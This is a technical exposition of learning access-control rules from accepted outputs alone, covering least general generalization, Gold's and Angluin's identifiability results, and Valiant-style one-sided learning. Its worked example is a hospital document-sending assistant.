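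The learner can generalize the current rule as each output arrives, without storing the log, and the order of the outputs doesn't affect the result. In the hospital example, the rule starts as the first request. The sorts of the document, recipient and patient can then each become more general once before the rule matches the intended one, so at most three later requests change it. Of the 1,770 possible pairs of permitted requests, 540 are enough to produce the intended rule. Each of these pairs is what learning theorists call a tell-tale set, a finite set of examples that no candidate rule narrower than the intended one covers.

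The guarantee also requires every pair of sorts to have a single join, and ordinary taxonomies often don't meet this requirement. Frisch and Page (1990), in *Generalization with Taxonomic Information*, give the example of Clyde and Jumbo, who both eat peanuts and are both elephants and circus animals. The generalizations "elephants eat peanuts" and "circus animals eat peanuts" are equally specific. If the first is the intended rule, a learner that picks the second will wrongly conclude that circus lions eat peanuts. Adding the sort "circus elephant" restores a single join but makes the first guess narrower. Without such repairs, the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the expressions. Two short facts about elephants who love their mothers already have six maximally specific generalizations in Frisch and Page's taxonomy.

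There can also be more than one best generalization when the order of items doesn't matter. For example, suppose a form needs three signatures, and one accepted copy is signed by two nurses and a surgeon and another by two surgeons and a nurse. By a result that Cerna and Kutsia report, there are two best generalizations, "two of the same kind and one other" and "a nurse, a surgeon and one other". Neither covers all the cases that the other does. Under some other algebraic laws, there are infinitely many best generalizations, or none.

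### Coincidences and incomplete records

Suppose the log also records a channel, and both documents were sent by email. Feature Induction adds `channel`, and the join of email with email is email, so the learned rule permits only email. If the hospital also allows fax, the rule blocks half of the 120 permitted requests. The first accepted fax removes the condition, just as the first afternoon request removed "in the morning". If the hospital bought its fax machine after the log ended, the condition stays because the log contains no faxes.

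Coincidences of identity can also become conditions. Suppose each request names the person who asked for the document, and in both logged cases the recipient asked for it. The pair (R₁, R₂) then appears a second time, and Coreference Induction adds the condition that people may receive only what they asked for themselves. The two outputs support this condition and the same-patient condition equally. A single accepted request in which a nurse asked for a report on a surgeon's behalf would remove the condition that recipients must ask for themselves.

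An incomplete record causes the opposite error by making the rule too permissive. Feature Induction requires both terms to have the feature, so a feature that is missing from one record disappears from the rule. If a clerk leaves `assigned_to` blank once, the learned rule sends medical documents to any clinician. No later accepted output will correct this, because generalization only removes conditions. For a hospital, this error is much worse than a rule that is too strict because of a coincidence in a complete log, since that rule loosens once somebody does things differently.

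### Kinds that no example mentioned

Step 3 of the worked example generalized beyond the evidence. Neither accepted output involved a prescription, but 20 of the 60 requests that the rule permits do, because the join of `lab_report` and `x_ray` is `medical`, which also includes prescriptions. In the hospital's hierarchy, as in the ontologies that Aït-Kaci describes, a broad sort may contain more than the narrower sorts in the examples. If the join were instead read as a union, as Aït-Kaci and Sasaki read it, the rule would not permit requests involving prescriptions.

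The single-term guarantee still holds here. If T is one term, its sort for documents lies above both `lab_report` and `x_ray`, so it also lies above their join and includes prescriptions. But T may not be one term. Suppose the hospital wants clinicians to receive lab reports and x-rays but sends prescriptions by another route. That policy permits 40 requests, but no sort in the hierarchy covers exactly those two kinds, so the lgg wrongly permits 20 more. Adding a sort `diagnostic` above the two kinds and below `medical` fixes this. If the policy did include prescriptions, the learner would then have to see an accepted one before permitting them.

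A finer hierarchy therefore makes each generalization smaller and the learner slower. In the extreme case, every set of document kinds, of recipient kinds and of patients has its own sort. From Ann's and Ben's requests, the learner would then permit eight requests: the two it saw and six recombinations, such as Ann's x-ray to Ann's nurse. Allowing "or" between whole descriptions removes even those six. Baader, Sertkaya and Turhan observe that in description logics that allow this, the most specific concept above several others is just their disjunction, and building it teaches the learner nothing new. The learner generalizes only where its language cannot describe exactly what it has seen.

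### Policies with more than one permitted pattern

Many policies cannot be written as a single term, however good the hierarchy is. Suppose the hospital also lets invoices go to the insurer assigned to the same patient. This adds 10 permitted requests, for a total of 70, and two clauses describe all 70 exactly. When the log includes an invoice, a learner limited to one term has to replace `medical` and `invoice` with their join, `document`, and `clinician` and `insurer` with theirs, `recipient`. The resulting rule keeps only the same-patient condition and permits 160 requests. Of the 90 it wrongly permits, 30 send medical documents to insurers, 30 send them to receptionists, and 30 send invoices to somebody other than the insurer. The learner would produce the same rule even if it saw all 70 requests that the policy permits.

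The result is still the best single term available. In *Inferring Descriptive Generalisations of Formal Languages*, Freydenberger and Reidenbach study learners that seek a similar result, a pattern that covers the whole target and that no other admissible pattern fits more closely. Such learners succeed on some families of languages that no learner can identify exactly, and a short, readable approximation is often useful. But success depends on which patterns are admissible. As Freydenberger and Reidenbach point out, if the only admissible pattern is a single variable, a learner that always outputs it succeeds on every language. Their approximations also always err by covering too much, so a rule meant to keep lab reports away from insurers could let some through.

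In *Least Generalizations and Greatest Specializations of Sets of Clauses*, Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf mention the obvious remedy of dividing the accepted outputs into groups and taking the lgg of each. Choosing the groups is difficult. If the log holds Ann's request, Ben's request, and an invoice about a third patient, Cara, sent to Cara's insurer, there are five ways to group the three outputs.

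| Groups | Requests permitted | Forbidden requests let through | Permitted requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann; Ben; Cara | 3 | 0 | 67 |
| Ann and Ben; Cara | 61 | 0 | 9 |
| Ann and Cara; Ben | 160 | 90 | 0 |
| Ben and Cara; Ann | 160 | 90 | 0 |
| Ann, Ben and Cara | 160 | 90 | 0 |

We want the grouping in the second row, which a second accepted invoice would complete, but all five groupings cover the log. A preference for few clauses selects the last row, and a preference for specific rules selects the first. One rejected output, such as a refusal to send Ann's lab report to Ann's insurer, would eliminate the bottom three rows, and the preference for few clauses would then select the right grouping. With accepted outputs alone, something else has to limit the merging. Sasaki's ψ-term learner and RHB+, an ILP system that learns from positive data with a typed version of the lgg, both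 use the operation within a larger procedure that can produce several clauses.

### Clauses and background knowledge

The lgg also works on whole clauses, which lets a learner use facts that are not part of the request itself. Plotkin's doctoral thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference*, shows that any two clauses have an lgg when there is no background knowledge. To compute it, the program pairs every part of one clause with every part of the other that has the same predicate and plays the same role (conclusion or condition), and generalizes each pair with a shared table of variables. Ann's request becomes

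```
permitted(d1, r1) :- lab_report(d1), medical(d1), about(d1, ann),
                     nurse(r1), clinician(r1), assigned_to(r1, ann).
```

and Ben's has the same form, with `x_ray` and `surgeon`. Each clause has 7 parts, which makes 49 pairs, but only 5 of the pairs match. They give exactly the four-condition clause that defines the intended rule.

That result depended on someone choosing six relevant facts. If nobody has chosen them, a program can attach the entire background to each example, an approach that Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf trace to Plotkin and identify as the basis of the ILP system Golem. The rule can then become very large, because the lgg of two clauses can have as many parts as the product of their lengths. The hospital's background consists of 210 facts about its 40 documents and 40 recipients, including derived facts about which documents are medical and which recipients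 are clinicians. After two accepted outputs the rule has 5,300 conditions, and after three it has 171,000. Nearly all of them are redundant ("some document is about some patient"), but the program still has to find and delete them. ψ-terms avoid most of this growth because a feature has only one value and pairs only with the same feature. In the worked example there were 16 possible pairs of variables, and the program reached 4.

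Subsumption, the ordering behind all these results, also misses some logical connections. Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf give an abstract example that can be applied to a staff rota. One rule is that a valid rota for three nurses stays valid if they all rotate up one place, and the other is that it stays valid if they rotate down one place. The rules are logically equivalent, since rotating up twice is the same as rotating down once. But their lgg under subsumption is the rule that if any rota is valid, every rota is.

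The natural response is to replace subsumption with logical implication, preferably implication that takes background knowledge into account. But then a least generalization may not exist, even under plain implication among Horn clauses, the usual ILP form with at most one conclusion. Suppose one rule is "if a number n has some property, so does n + 2" and another is "if n has it, so does n + 3". Two broader rules each imply both: "if n has it, so does n + 1" and "if any number has it, every number from 2 upwards does". Neither broader rule implies the other, and no Horn clause that implies both original rules is more specific than either of these broader rules.

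With background knowledge, the problem appears even in languages without function symbols. Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf give a counterexample, retold here with alarms in a ward. Suppose the background knowledge is that Ann and Ben may each enter the ward if any alarm is ringing, and the accepted outputs are that Ann may enter and that Ben may enter. Both outputs follow from "everybody may enter, or alarm 1 is ringing", because either alternative lets them both in. They also follow from the weaker statement "everybody may enter, or alarm 1 is ringing, or alarm 2 is ringing", and adding alarm 3 makes it weaker still. Each added alarm gives a more specific generalization, so if the language has an unlimited supply of alarm names, there is no most specific one.

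A least generalization does exist in some restricted cases. Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf prove this for background knowledge that consists only of facts without function symbols, provided the examples include at least one function-free clause that isn't trivially true. Their result doesn't cover background rules such as "every lab report is medical", although a program can first list the facts that follow from such rules. Boytcheva and Markov (2002), in *An algorithm for inducing least generalization under relative implication*, allow some rules in the background and learn from positive examples only. Among other restrictions, they ban recursion and require every variable in a rule's conclusion to appear in its conditions. In one of their examples, small fluffy dogs are cuddly pets, and so are fluffy cats. Subsumption alone keeps only the shared condition and concludes that anything fluffy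 is a cuddly pet. Given the background knowledge that cats are small and that cats and dogs are pets, their algorithm concludes that small, fluffy pets are cuddly pets.

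## When accepted outputs determine the specification in the limit

If the intended specification is a single ψ-term and the records are complete, the least general generalization (lgg) never overgeneralizes, and two well-chosen requests are enough to find the specification. In his 1967 paper on language learning, E. Mark Gold asked more broadly which families of specifications a learner can recover from accepted outputs.

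### Gold's model and his negative result

In Gold's model, the learner revises its guess after each accepted output. It knows a family of candidate specifications but not which member is the target. The outputs arrive in a sequence called a text, which contains every output the target permits and no others, in any order and with any number of repetitions. The learner identifies the target in the limit if, on every text for that target, its guesses eventually settle permanently on one correct candidate. A family is identifiable if one learner can do this for all its members. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) points out that identifying a single specification is trivial, because a learner that always guessed that specification would succeed. The results below also assume that a program can check whether any given candidate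 permits any given output.

Every family of specifications for the ten-patient hospital is identifiable. The learner can guess any candidate that covers the log, provided no narrower candidate also covers it. Once the log contains every output the target permits, only the target meets this condition. Gold's difficulty arises when there are infinitely many possible outputs, so suppose the hospital admits new patients without end, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

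Gold proved that no learner can identify a family that contains every finite set of outputs and at least one infinite set. To see why, suppose a learner identifies every finite set, and let the requests r₁, r₂, r₃, ... make up the infinite specification. The log repeats r₁ until the learner guesses {r₁}, which must happen because a log that repeated r₁ forever would be a text for {r₁}. The log then repeats r₂ until the learner guesses {r₁, r₂}, which must happen for the same reason, and continues with r₃ and so on. The complete log contains every request in the infinite specification and no others, so it is a text for that specification. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it fails to identify the specification.

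The proof works for any family that contains a growing chain of finite sets and their infinite union, even if the family lacks other finite sets. In the growing hospital, the rules "only documents about patients 1 to n", one for each n, form such a chain, and "documents about any patient" is their union.

The sets don't have to be finite either. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove this with sequences of integers, which can be read as dates. The candidates are "from day n onwards", for every integer n, and "any day". The log lists days 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from day 0 onwards". It then lists day −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from day −1 onwards". If this continues forever, every day eventually appears, so the target is "any day", but the learner guesses wrong infinitely often.

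These logs are built to mislead, and Muggleton's reply to Gold, which the next section covers, is to assume that examples arrive at random.

### Tell-tales

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a family avoids Gold's obstacle, and so is identifiable, if and only if some procedure can list the members of a tell-tale for each candidate. A tell-tale is a finite set of the candidate's outputs that no narrower candidate in the family covers. The procedure doesn't have to indicate when a list is complete.

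In the growing hospital, the rule "documents about any patient" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of requests has a highest patient number n, and the narrower rule "only patients 1 to n" also covers every request in the set.

Tell-tales are necessary because of a result that Lange and colleagues attribute to Blum and Blum. If a learner identifies a specification L, then some finite sequence of L's outputs makes it settle permanently on L, whichever of L's outputs come next. Otherwise, one could build a text on which the learner never settles by listing all of L's outputs and repeatedly adding ones that change its guess. The outputs in the settling sequence form a tell-tale. If a narrower candidate covered them all, a text for that candidate could begin with the same sequence, and the learner would wrongly stay on L.

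Listed tell-tales are also sufficient, because a learner can use them to search the candidates in a fixed numbered order. After n outputs, the learner searches the first n candidates and picks the earliest one that covers the log and whose tell-tale, as far as the procedure has listed it, is in the log. The target meets both conditions from some point on. An earlier candidate that fails to permit something in the target will eventually fail to cover the log. An earlier candidate that is broader than the target has a tell-tale that the target cannot cover entirely, so the procedure will eventually list an output that never appears in the log. The learner therefore settles on the target, or on an earlier candidate that permits exactly the same outputs.

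Although accepted outputs can never refute a rule that is too broad, the learner adopts such a rule only after seeing outputs that no narrower candidate can explain. Among the seven rules in the earlier table, for example, "any document to any recipient" has a tell-tale of one request, such as patient 3's invoice going to patient 4's nurse. An assistant that follows the intended rule never produces that request.

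A learner may still have to guess specifications that permit too much before it reaches the correct one. If the procedure does signal when each tell-tale is complete, the learner can wait for the whole set and never overgeneralize. Lange and colleagues describe an identifiable family for which every successful learner sometimes overgeneralizes. Eventual correctness would do little to protect a hospital that put each guess into use as it arrived.

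### Finite thickness and finite elasticity

Angluin offered a simpler test than checking each candidate for a tell-tale. A family has finite thickness if only finitely many candidates permit any given output, and every family with this property is identifiable. A tell-tale for a candidate can be built from any one output it permits. For each narrower candidate that also permits that output, the tell-tale includes another output that the original candidate permits and the narrower one forbids. The set is finite because there are only finitely many such narrower candidates, and none of them permits every output in it.

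Small changes to the rule language can destroy the property. Angluin studied string patterns in which some parts may repeat. If a repeatable part must occur at least once, only finitely many patterns fit a given string, and the family is identifiable. If a repeatable part may also be absent, a pattern can contain any number of parts that the string doesn't use. Lange and colleagues report that this family is not identifiable once the alphabet has two letters.

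A learner can succeed without finite thickness. In the family of all sets of exactly two requests in the growing hospital, each request belongs to infinitely many sets, but the learner can identify the target once two different requests have appeared. This family has finite elasticity, a weaker condition due to Wright. The condition can be described as a contest in which the learner names a candidate that permits every output so far, and an opponent refutes it with a new output that it doesn't permit. A family has finite elasticity if no such contest can go on forever. With two-request sets, the contest ends at the third different request because no candidate permits all three.

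Wright proved that a family with finite elasticity is identifiable and that, for any fixed k, the family of all unions of at most k of its members also has finite elasticity. This matters for policies because a specification with several independent clauses permits every output that at least one clause permits. The result fails without the limit k. Lange and colleagues give a family consisting of the set of all outputs and every set that contains a single output. Each output belongs to only two of these sets, but their unlimited unions include every finite set as well as the infinite set of all outputs, and Gold's theorem shows that such a family is not identifiable.

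Finite elasticity isn't necessary either. The family of all finite sets lacks it, since the opponent can always add another output, but a learner can identify every finite set by guessing exactly the outputs in the log so far. Gold's obstacle arises when the family also contains an infinite set.

### Systems with a bounded number of rules

Clauses in a logic program often depend on one another, so the program as a whole can permit more than the union of what its clauses permit separately. Shinohara (1990), in *Inductive Inference of Monotonic Formal Systems from Positive Data*, uses this program for strings, in which `aX` means the letter a followed by the string X:

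```
p(a, b, c).
p(aX, bY, cZ) :- p(X, Y, Z).
q(XYZ)        :- p(X, Y, Z).
```

The predicate `q` permits abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc and so on. None of the three clauses permits any of these strings under `q` by itself.

Shinohara's theorem applies to rule systems that meet two conditions. First, adding a rule must never make an accepted output unacceptable. Second, for every finite set of outputs and every n, the systems of at most n rules that need all their rules to cover the set must define only finitely many specifications. Then, for every n, the specifications definable with at most n rules can be identified in the limit from accepted outputs alone.

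The proof shows by induction on n that the family has finite elasticity. Suppose the contest could go on forever with systems of at most n rules. If there is a fixed initial part of the log for which every later system needs all its rules, then those systems define only finitely many specifications, and the opponent runs out of new ones to refute. Otherwise, however long the log gets, some later system has a rule that isn't needed for a long initial part of it. Removing superfluous rules from such systems gives an endless contest with systems of at most n − 1 rules, which is impossible by the induction hypothesis.

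*Inductive Inference from Positive Data is Powerful* (Shinohara, 1989) proved the result earlier for string programs in which each clause's conditions are never longer in total than its conclusion. Such a program cannot use a clause whose conclusion is longer than the output it helps to derive, so only finitely many clauses are useful for a finite log. The learner needs examples only of the final predicate, `q`, and can work out the intermediate predicate, `p`. A hospital log could likewise record which requests went through without recording the intermediate judgments behind them.

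The theorem doesn't cover all policies. Its first condition excludes exceptions written with negation as failure, such as a patient's objection. Its application to Prolog also excludes variables that occur only in a clause's conditions, like P in the original four-condition hospital clause. *Inductive Inference of Prolog Programs with Linear Data Dependency from Positive Data* (Arimura and Shinohara, 1993) allows some of these variables, provided that the data passed between conditions doesn't grow. This result requires limits on both the number of clauses and the number of conditions per clause. Without the limit on conditions, even programs of at most four clauses can define a growing chain of finite sets and their infinite union, so Gold's argument applies.

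### Application to ψ-terms

The following application to ψ-terms is derived here from those results and is not a theorem from the papers. It assumes finitely many sorts and features, and finite records without loops. A rule covers a record only if the record contains every feature and coreference that the rule mentions.

Every single-term generalization of a record comes from choosing which feature paths and coreferences to keep and which equal or broader sort to put in each place. A record without loops has finitely many paths, so it has finitely many generalizations. Single-term specifications therefore have finite thickness and are identifiable in the limit.

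In the ten-patient hospital, suppose the log begins with Ann's lab report going to Ann's nurse. The rule's sort for documents can be `lab_report`, `medical` or `document`, and its sort for recipients can be `nurse`, `clinician` or `recipient`. The condition on the patients can take five forms: both are Ann, both are the same, the document's patient is Ann, the recipient's patient is Ann, or there is no restriction. Exactly 45 different single-term specifications therefore cover the request. After Ben's x-ray goes to Ben's surgeon, eight are left. They combine `medical` or `document` with `clinician` or `recipient`, and either require the same patient or don't. The intended rule is the lgg of the two requests and therefore the narrowest of the eight, so the pair is a tell-tale for it.

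Having infinitely many patients does not prevent learning in the limit here, even if each has its own sort, because only `patient` and ⊤ lie above any of those sorts. The family no longer contains the chain "patients 1 to n" because no sort covers exactly those patients.

Specifications with at most k such terms are also identifiable, by Wright's result. In the earlier example with Ann's, Ben's and Cara's requests, a limit of two clauses leads to the right grouping, because the other two-clause groupings permit everything the right one permits and more. But the designer has to supply the limit. If the number of clauses is unlimited and every patient has their own sort, a specification can list any finite set of requests in the growing hospital, so Gold's obstacle applies again. Removing the patients' individual sorts from the rule language would avoid the obstacle, because only finitely many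 different clauses about these documents and recipients would remain.

Loops are a problem even for a single term, because they can give it infinitely many generalizations. Suppose the feature `relieved_by` links each nurse to the nurse who takes over, every rota eventually returns to its first nurse, and rotas of every length occur. A nurse on a three-person rota satisfies the rule "the third successor is the same nurse". Unrolling the loop gives broader rules about the sixth successor, the ninth and so on.

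Now suppose the hospital permits any nurse to do something, whatever the rota. If the log contains nurses from rotas of three, four and six people, the rule "the twelfth successor is the same nurse" covers them all but excludes a nurse on a five-person rota. For any finite log, a common multiple of the rota lengths gives another rule of this kind. "Any nurse" therefore has no tell-tale, so the family is not identifiable. Limiting the number of variables in a rule would restore finite thickness.

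### What rejections and questions add

A learner that also sees rejected outputs doesn't need tell-tales. Shinohara cites Gold's result that if the learner eventually sees every possible output labeled as accepted or rejected, it can identify the target in any family whose candidates a program can list and check. The learner goes through the list and keeps the first candidate consistent with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate eventually conflicts with a label, so the learner reaches a correct one and keeps it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan explain that with accepted outputs alone, the same procedure can get stuck on a candidate that is too broad and comes before the target in the list.

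A learner that may ask "is this permitted?" can produce the labels itself. It can also choose informative cases, so it may need far fewer of them. After Ann's and Ben's requests, three questions are enough to separate the eight single-term candidates:

| Question | Answer | What the answer settles | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Ann's invoice go to Ann's nurse? | No | The document sort is `medical`, not `document` | 4 |
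| May Ann's lab report go to Ann's insurer? | No | The recipient sort is `clinician`, not `recipient` | 2 |
| May Ann's lab report go to Ben's nurse? | No | The patients must match | 1 |

Each question changes one detail of an accepted request, so a "no" shows which sort or coreference matters. The narrowest-rule learner had already produced the same rule without questions, but it couldn't establish that the rule was final. The three answers do so by ruling out every other single-term rule.

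The learner can also ask questions starting from a single accepted request, such as one for Ann's lab report. It asks about an x-ray (yes) and an invoice (no), which places the document boundary at `medical`. It does the same with a surgeon and a receptionist, and then with Ben's lab report and Ann's lab report each going to Ben's nurse. The six answers reduce 45 candidates to one.

This all assumes that the policy is a single term. If prescriptions follow a different route, as in an earlier example, these answers still lead the learner to `medical`. The learner could discover the mistake by asking one more question, about a prescription, but not from any log of accepted outputs.

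### Producing new outputs without finding the rule

The date example also shows why Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem on generation can hold where identification is impossible. Once the log contains one date, every remaining candidate permits all later dates. A program can therefore produce later dates forever without determining whether the target is "from day 0 onwards" or "any day".

In harder families, the remaining candidates may have no unseen output in common, so the general algorithm generates from a single candidate. The program lists the candidates and, after t outputs, checks the first t of them. A candidate is critical if it covers the log and is contained in every earlier candidate that also covers the log. Each critical candidate is therefore contained in all the earlier critical ones. The program produces an unseen output from the last critical candidate.

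The target becomes critical at some point and stays critical, because every earlier candidate that doesn't contain it eventually conflicts with the log. Once the program's search has also reached the target, the last critical candidate is either the target or a subset of it, so everything the program produces is permitted. The program never determines which critical candidate is the target. It only checks whether a given candidate permits a given output, and it never gets feedback on its own outputs.

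For a finite family of infinite sets, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation succeeds after a fixed number of different examples, whatever the target and the order of the examples. Identification has no such bound, even with two candidates. If the target is either all strings or all strings of even length, any number of even-length examples leaves both possible, but even-length strings are safe to produce in either case.

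In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) ask how quickly a generator can succeed in general. One ideal is that the number of examples it needs may depend on the target but not on the order in which the examples appear. According to *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024), Charikar and Pabbaraju show that no algorithm can guarantee this if it can only ask whether a given item belongs to a given candidate language.

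Safe generation sacrifices breadth. The date program, for example, never produces a date earlier than the first one it saw. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the narrowing of their general algorithm's outputs to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a small part of the variety in its training data. They left open whether this loss is unavoidable. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* reports resolving the question for a large family of language models. Under a strict notion of breadth, a program must, from some point on, always draw from exactly the set that the target permits. Angluin's argument that tell-tales are necessary applies to that set just as it applies to a named guess, so full breadth is impossible for any family in which some candidate has no tell-tale.

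The same argument applies to judging requests that other people make. A program that memorizes the log will eventually judge each request correctly, because every permitted request appears at some point and forbidden ones never do. But it refuses every new request until somebody else has had it accepted. A program whose judgments are all correct from some point on would have found the specification, even if it never stated it. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Gold's setting for a similar judging task, detecting false outputs from language models.

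### When no candidate fits

So far the target has always belonged to the family. *Inductive Inference of an Approximate Concept from Positive Data* (Mukouchi, 1993) drops this assumption and requires the learner to settle on a minimal candidate, one that covers the target when no narrower candidate does. Finite thickness is enough for this whenever such a candidate exists. For the earlier policy that also lets invoices go to insurers, the minimal single term is the overly broad same-patient rule that the learner reached.

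A learner would be more useful if it could also report that none of its candidates is right. Mukouchi recalls earlier work with Arikawa on learners that either identify the target or reject the whole family after finitely many examples. Such learners exist for some rich families when given both accepted and rejected outputs, but only for very small families when given accepted outputs alone. The single-term learner above therefore cannot detect that it needs a second clause.

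*Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) studies a version of the problem in which examples come independently from an arbitrary probability distribution and need not fit any candidate. A candidate's error is the probability that the next example falls outside it, and the learner tries to match the infimum of the errors in the family. The learner's expected excess error can shrink almost exponentially with the number of examples if some candidate attains the infimum, but arbitrarily slowly if none does.

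This measure doesn't penalize a candidate for permitting outputs that never occur, which the paper calls "statistically invisible". The candidate "any document to any recipient" therefore always has zero error. To address this, the paper adds a stricter goal, which is to find a lowest-error candidate such that no narrower candidate has the same error. The learner can reach this goal at an almost exponential rate if at least one lowest-error candidate has a tell-tale among the outputs that can occur. As evidence that this condition matters, the paper constructs a family in which any deterministic learner that succeeds whenever the condition holds must be wrong almost half the time, at infinitely many sample sizes, for some distribution where it fails to hold.

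Agnostic learning offers the hospital little protection against mistakes in the log, despite what the name may suggest. Suppose one logged request in a thousand sends an x-ray to the wrong patient's surgeon. The intended rule then has an error of 0.1%, while "medical documents to clinicians, whatever the patients" has none. Even the stricter goal rules out the intended rule, because it compares only the candidates with the lowest error.

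Generation also becomes harder. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju show that, without an assumption connecting the data to the family, every algorithm has some distribution on which it nearly always fails at infinitely many sample sizes. For a finite family, generation can succeed if some candidate permits only outputs that can occur in the data, even if the data also contain infinitely many outputs that no candidate permits. Finding the best candidate no longer guarantees valid new outputs, because that candidate may permit infinitely many outputs that never occur.

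### Wider data

Gold's texts eventually contain everything that the target permits, but a real log may never do so. Suppose the hospital's log records only night shifts, when no surgeon receives documents. The rules "medical documents to nurses, same patient" and "medical documents to clinicians, same patient" both cover every request in that log, and logging a thousand more nights would not rule out either one.

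*Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states the general criterion for a finite set of possible behaviors. Observations determine a property of the system if and only if every pair of behaviors that differ in that property also differ in something the observer can see. Behaviors that agree on everything observable are observationally equivalent, and only a wider range of observations can distinguish them.

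The criterion has been applied to tests of reasoning in language models, using seven artificial ways of answering. One updates its answers correctly when the facts change, and the other six fail in different ways, for example by repeating the old answer. All seven look the same on the original questions alone. A full set of 36 kinds of observation separates the correct one from the rest, but two well-chosen kinds are enough. The hospital's three questions are likewise enough to identify the correct one among its eight remaining candidates.

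Which additional data helps depends on which rival rule still fits. One accepted day-shift request in which a surgeon receives an x-ray eliminates the nurses-only rule. But accepted requests from every shift and ward can't eliminate the rule that also lets clinicians receive invoices, because they fit both that rule and the correct one. To tell those two apart, the learner needs a refused request for an invoice, or someone who can say whether the hospital would refuse one.

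## Random sampling and other assumptions that replace rejections

Gold's impossibility result relies on a log arranged to mislead the learner. If permitted outputs are sampled at random instead, an output's absence from the log is evidence that it is forbidden. For example, a hundred logged requests without an invoice would be unlikely if the assistant were allowed to send invoices.

### Guarantees for any distribution

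Valiant's learner receives accepted outputs drawn independently from a distribution. Whatever that distribution is, the learner must find a rule that permits nothing forbidden and misses few accepted outputs. The user picks a number h, and both the share of accepted outputs missed and the probability of failure must be at most 1/h. For h = 20, the learner must have at least a 95% chance of finding a rule that misses at most 5% of accepted outputs.

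k-CNF is one class of rules that a learner can learn in this sense from accepted outputs alone. A k-CNF rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, where each condition joins at most k simple statements or their negations with "or". The learner starts with every possible condition of this form, which no output can satisfy all at once, and deletes each condition that an accepted output violates. Every accepted output satisfies the intended conditions, so the learner never deletes those, and its current rule is always at least as strict as the intended one.

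This class includes a policy that defeated the single ψ-term. Suppose each record in the hospital has nine yes-or-no entries: one for each kind of document, one for each kind of recipient, and one for whether the two patients match. The policy that sends medical documents to clinicians and invoices to insurers, always for the same patient, permits 70 requests. Four conditions with at most two parts each describe it exactly:

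- The patients match.
- The recipient is not a receptionist.
- The document is not an invoice, or the recipient is an insurer.
- The document is an invoice, or the recipient is not an insurer.

A 2-CNF learner can therefore recover this policy from accepted outputs, once the designer has supplied the entry for matching patients.

Valiant bounds the number of outputs needed by considering an urn with marbles of S types. After 2h(S + ln h) random draws, the types not yet seen make up at most 1/h of the marbles, with probability above 1 − 1/h, whatever the proportions of the types. In the learner, each output that the current rule wrongly blocks deletes at least one condition, so the number of possible conditions takes the place of S. Nine entries allow 162 conditions with one or two parts, so for h = 20 the bound is 6,600 outputs. That is far too many for a hospital with ten patients, but the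 bound would be the same for ten thousand patients, because no entry mentions a particular patient.

*Some Results on Learning* (Natarajan, 1989) shows which families of candidates allow such guarantees. A family is learnable in this one-sided sense, from a number of outputs that grows only polynomially, if and only if it meets two conditions. The logarithm of the number of candidates must grow only polynomially with the length of the outputs, and the family must be closed under intersection, meaning that if two candidates overlap, the outputs that both permit also form a candidate.

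Closure gives the learner a safe guess, the intersection of all the candidates that cover the log. This intersection is itself a candidate, and the target contains it. To see why closure is necessary, suppose the overlap of two candidates is not a candidate, and the outputs in the log are drawn evenly from that overlap. Either candidate could be the target, so the learner's guess must lie inside both. If h is large enough, the guess must also cover the whole overlap. It would then have to be the overlap itself, which the family doesn't contain.

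The unification theorem that Aït-Kaci and Sasaki quote shows that single ψ-terms are closed under intersection, so the safe guess is the least general generalization (lgg). The ten-patient hospital has 6 × 6 × 122 = 4,392 different single-term specifications, from 6 sorts for the document, 6 for the recipient and 122 possible conditions on the patients. Natarajan's bound for N candidates is h(ln N + ln h) outputs, or 228 for these specifications when h = 20.

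Specifications with at most two clauses are not closed under intersection. Suppose one policy permits lab reports and invoices to go to anybody, and another permits nurses and insurers to receive anything. Each policy needs two clauses, but their overlap consists of four document-recipient pairs and needs four clauses. So no learner restricted to two clauses can offer the one-sided guarantee for every distribution. Lifting the limit restores closure, but if every patient has a sort, any set of requests becomes a candidate and the safe guess contains only the logged requests.

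Valiant left a related question open for monotone DNF, rules made up of alternatives without negation. If a learner knows that outputs are drawn uniformly at random, it can learn monotone DNF rules with a fixed number of alternatives from accepted outputs alone.

### Muggleton's score

Muggleton goes further and assumes that the learner knows how both rules and outputs are distributed. The motivation comes from an earlier paper. *Bayesian Inductive Logic Programming* (Muggleton, 1994) contrasted ILP's successes in areas such as drug design with theoretical results showing that even very restricted logic programs are hard to learn. It proposed that the two differ because real applications come with assumptions about distributions, which a Bayesian prior can represent.

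In the model, a teacher draws a target rule at random from a prior distribution over rules. The teacher then draws m outputs independently from a distribution D over all outputs, keeping only those that the target permits. Let g(H) be the share of all outputs that a rule H permits, weighted by D. If H is the target, each permitted output x has probability D(x)/g(H) of being the next one in the log, so the probability of the whole log E is

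```
p(E | H) = D(x₁)/g(H) × D(x₂)/g(H) × ... × D(xₘ)/g(H)
```

If H forbids any output in the log, the probability is 0. Bayes' theorem multiplies p(E | H) by the prior probability p(H) and divides by p(E). The factors D(x₁), ..., D(xₘ) and p(E) are the same for every rule that covers the log, so they only contribute a constant. Writing sz(H) for −ln p(H) and taking logarithms gives the score:

```
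ln p(H | E) = m ln(1/g(H)) − sz(H) + constant
```

If the prior makes longer rules less probable, sz(H) measures the rule's length in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The length counts against a rule only once, but every accepted output adds ln(1/g(H)) in the rule's favor, and this amount is larger for narrow rules than for broad ones.

Suppose that all 1,600 hospital requests are equally likely and that the intended rule is 4 nats longer than each of two broader alternatives.

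| Rule | Share permitted, g | Nats gained per output | Intended rule leads from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 0.0375 | 3.28 | |
| Without the same-patient condition | 0.375 | 0.98 | 2nd output |
| With `recipient` in place of `clinician` | 0.075 | 2.59 | 6th output |

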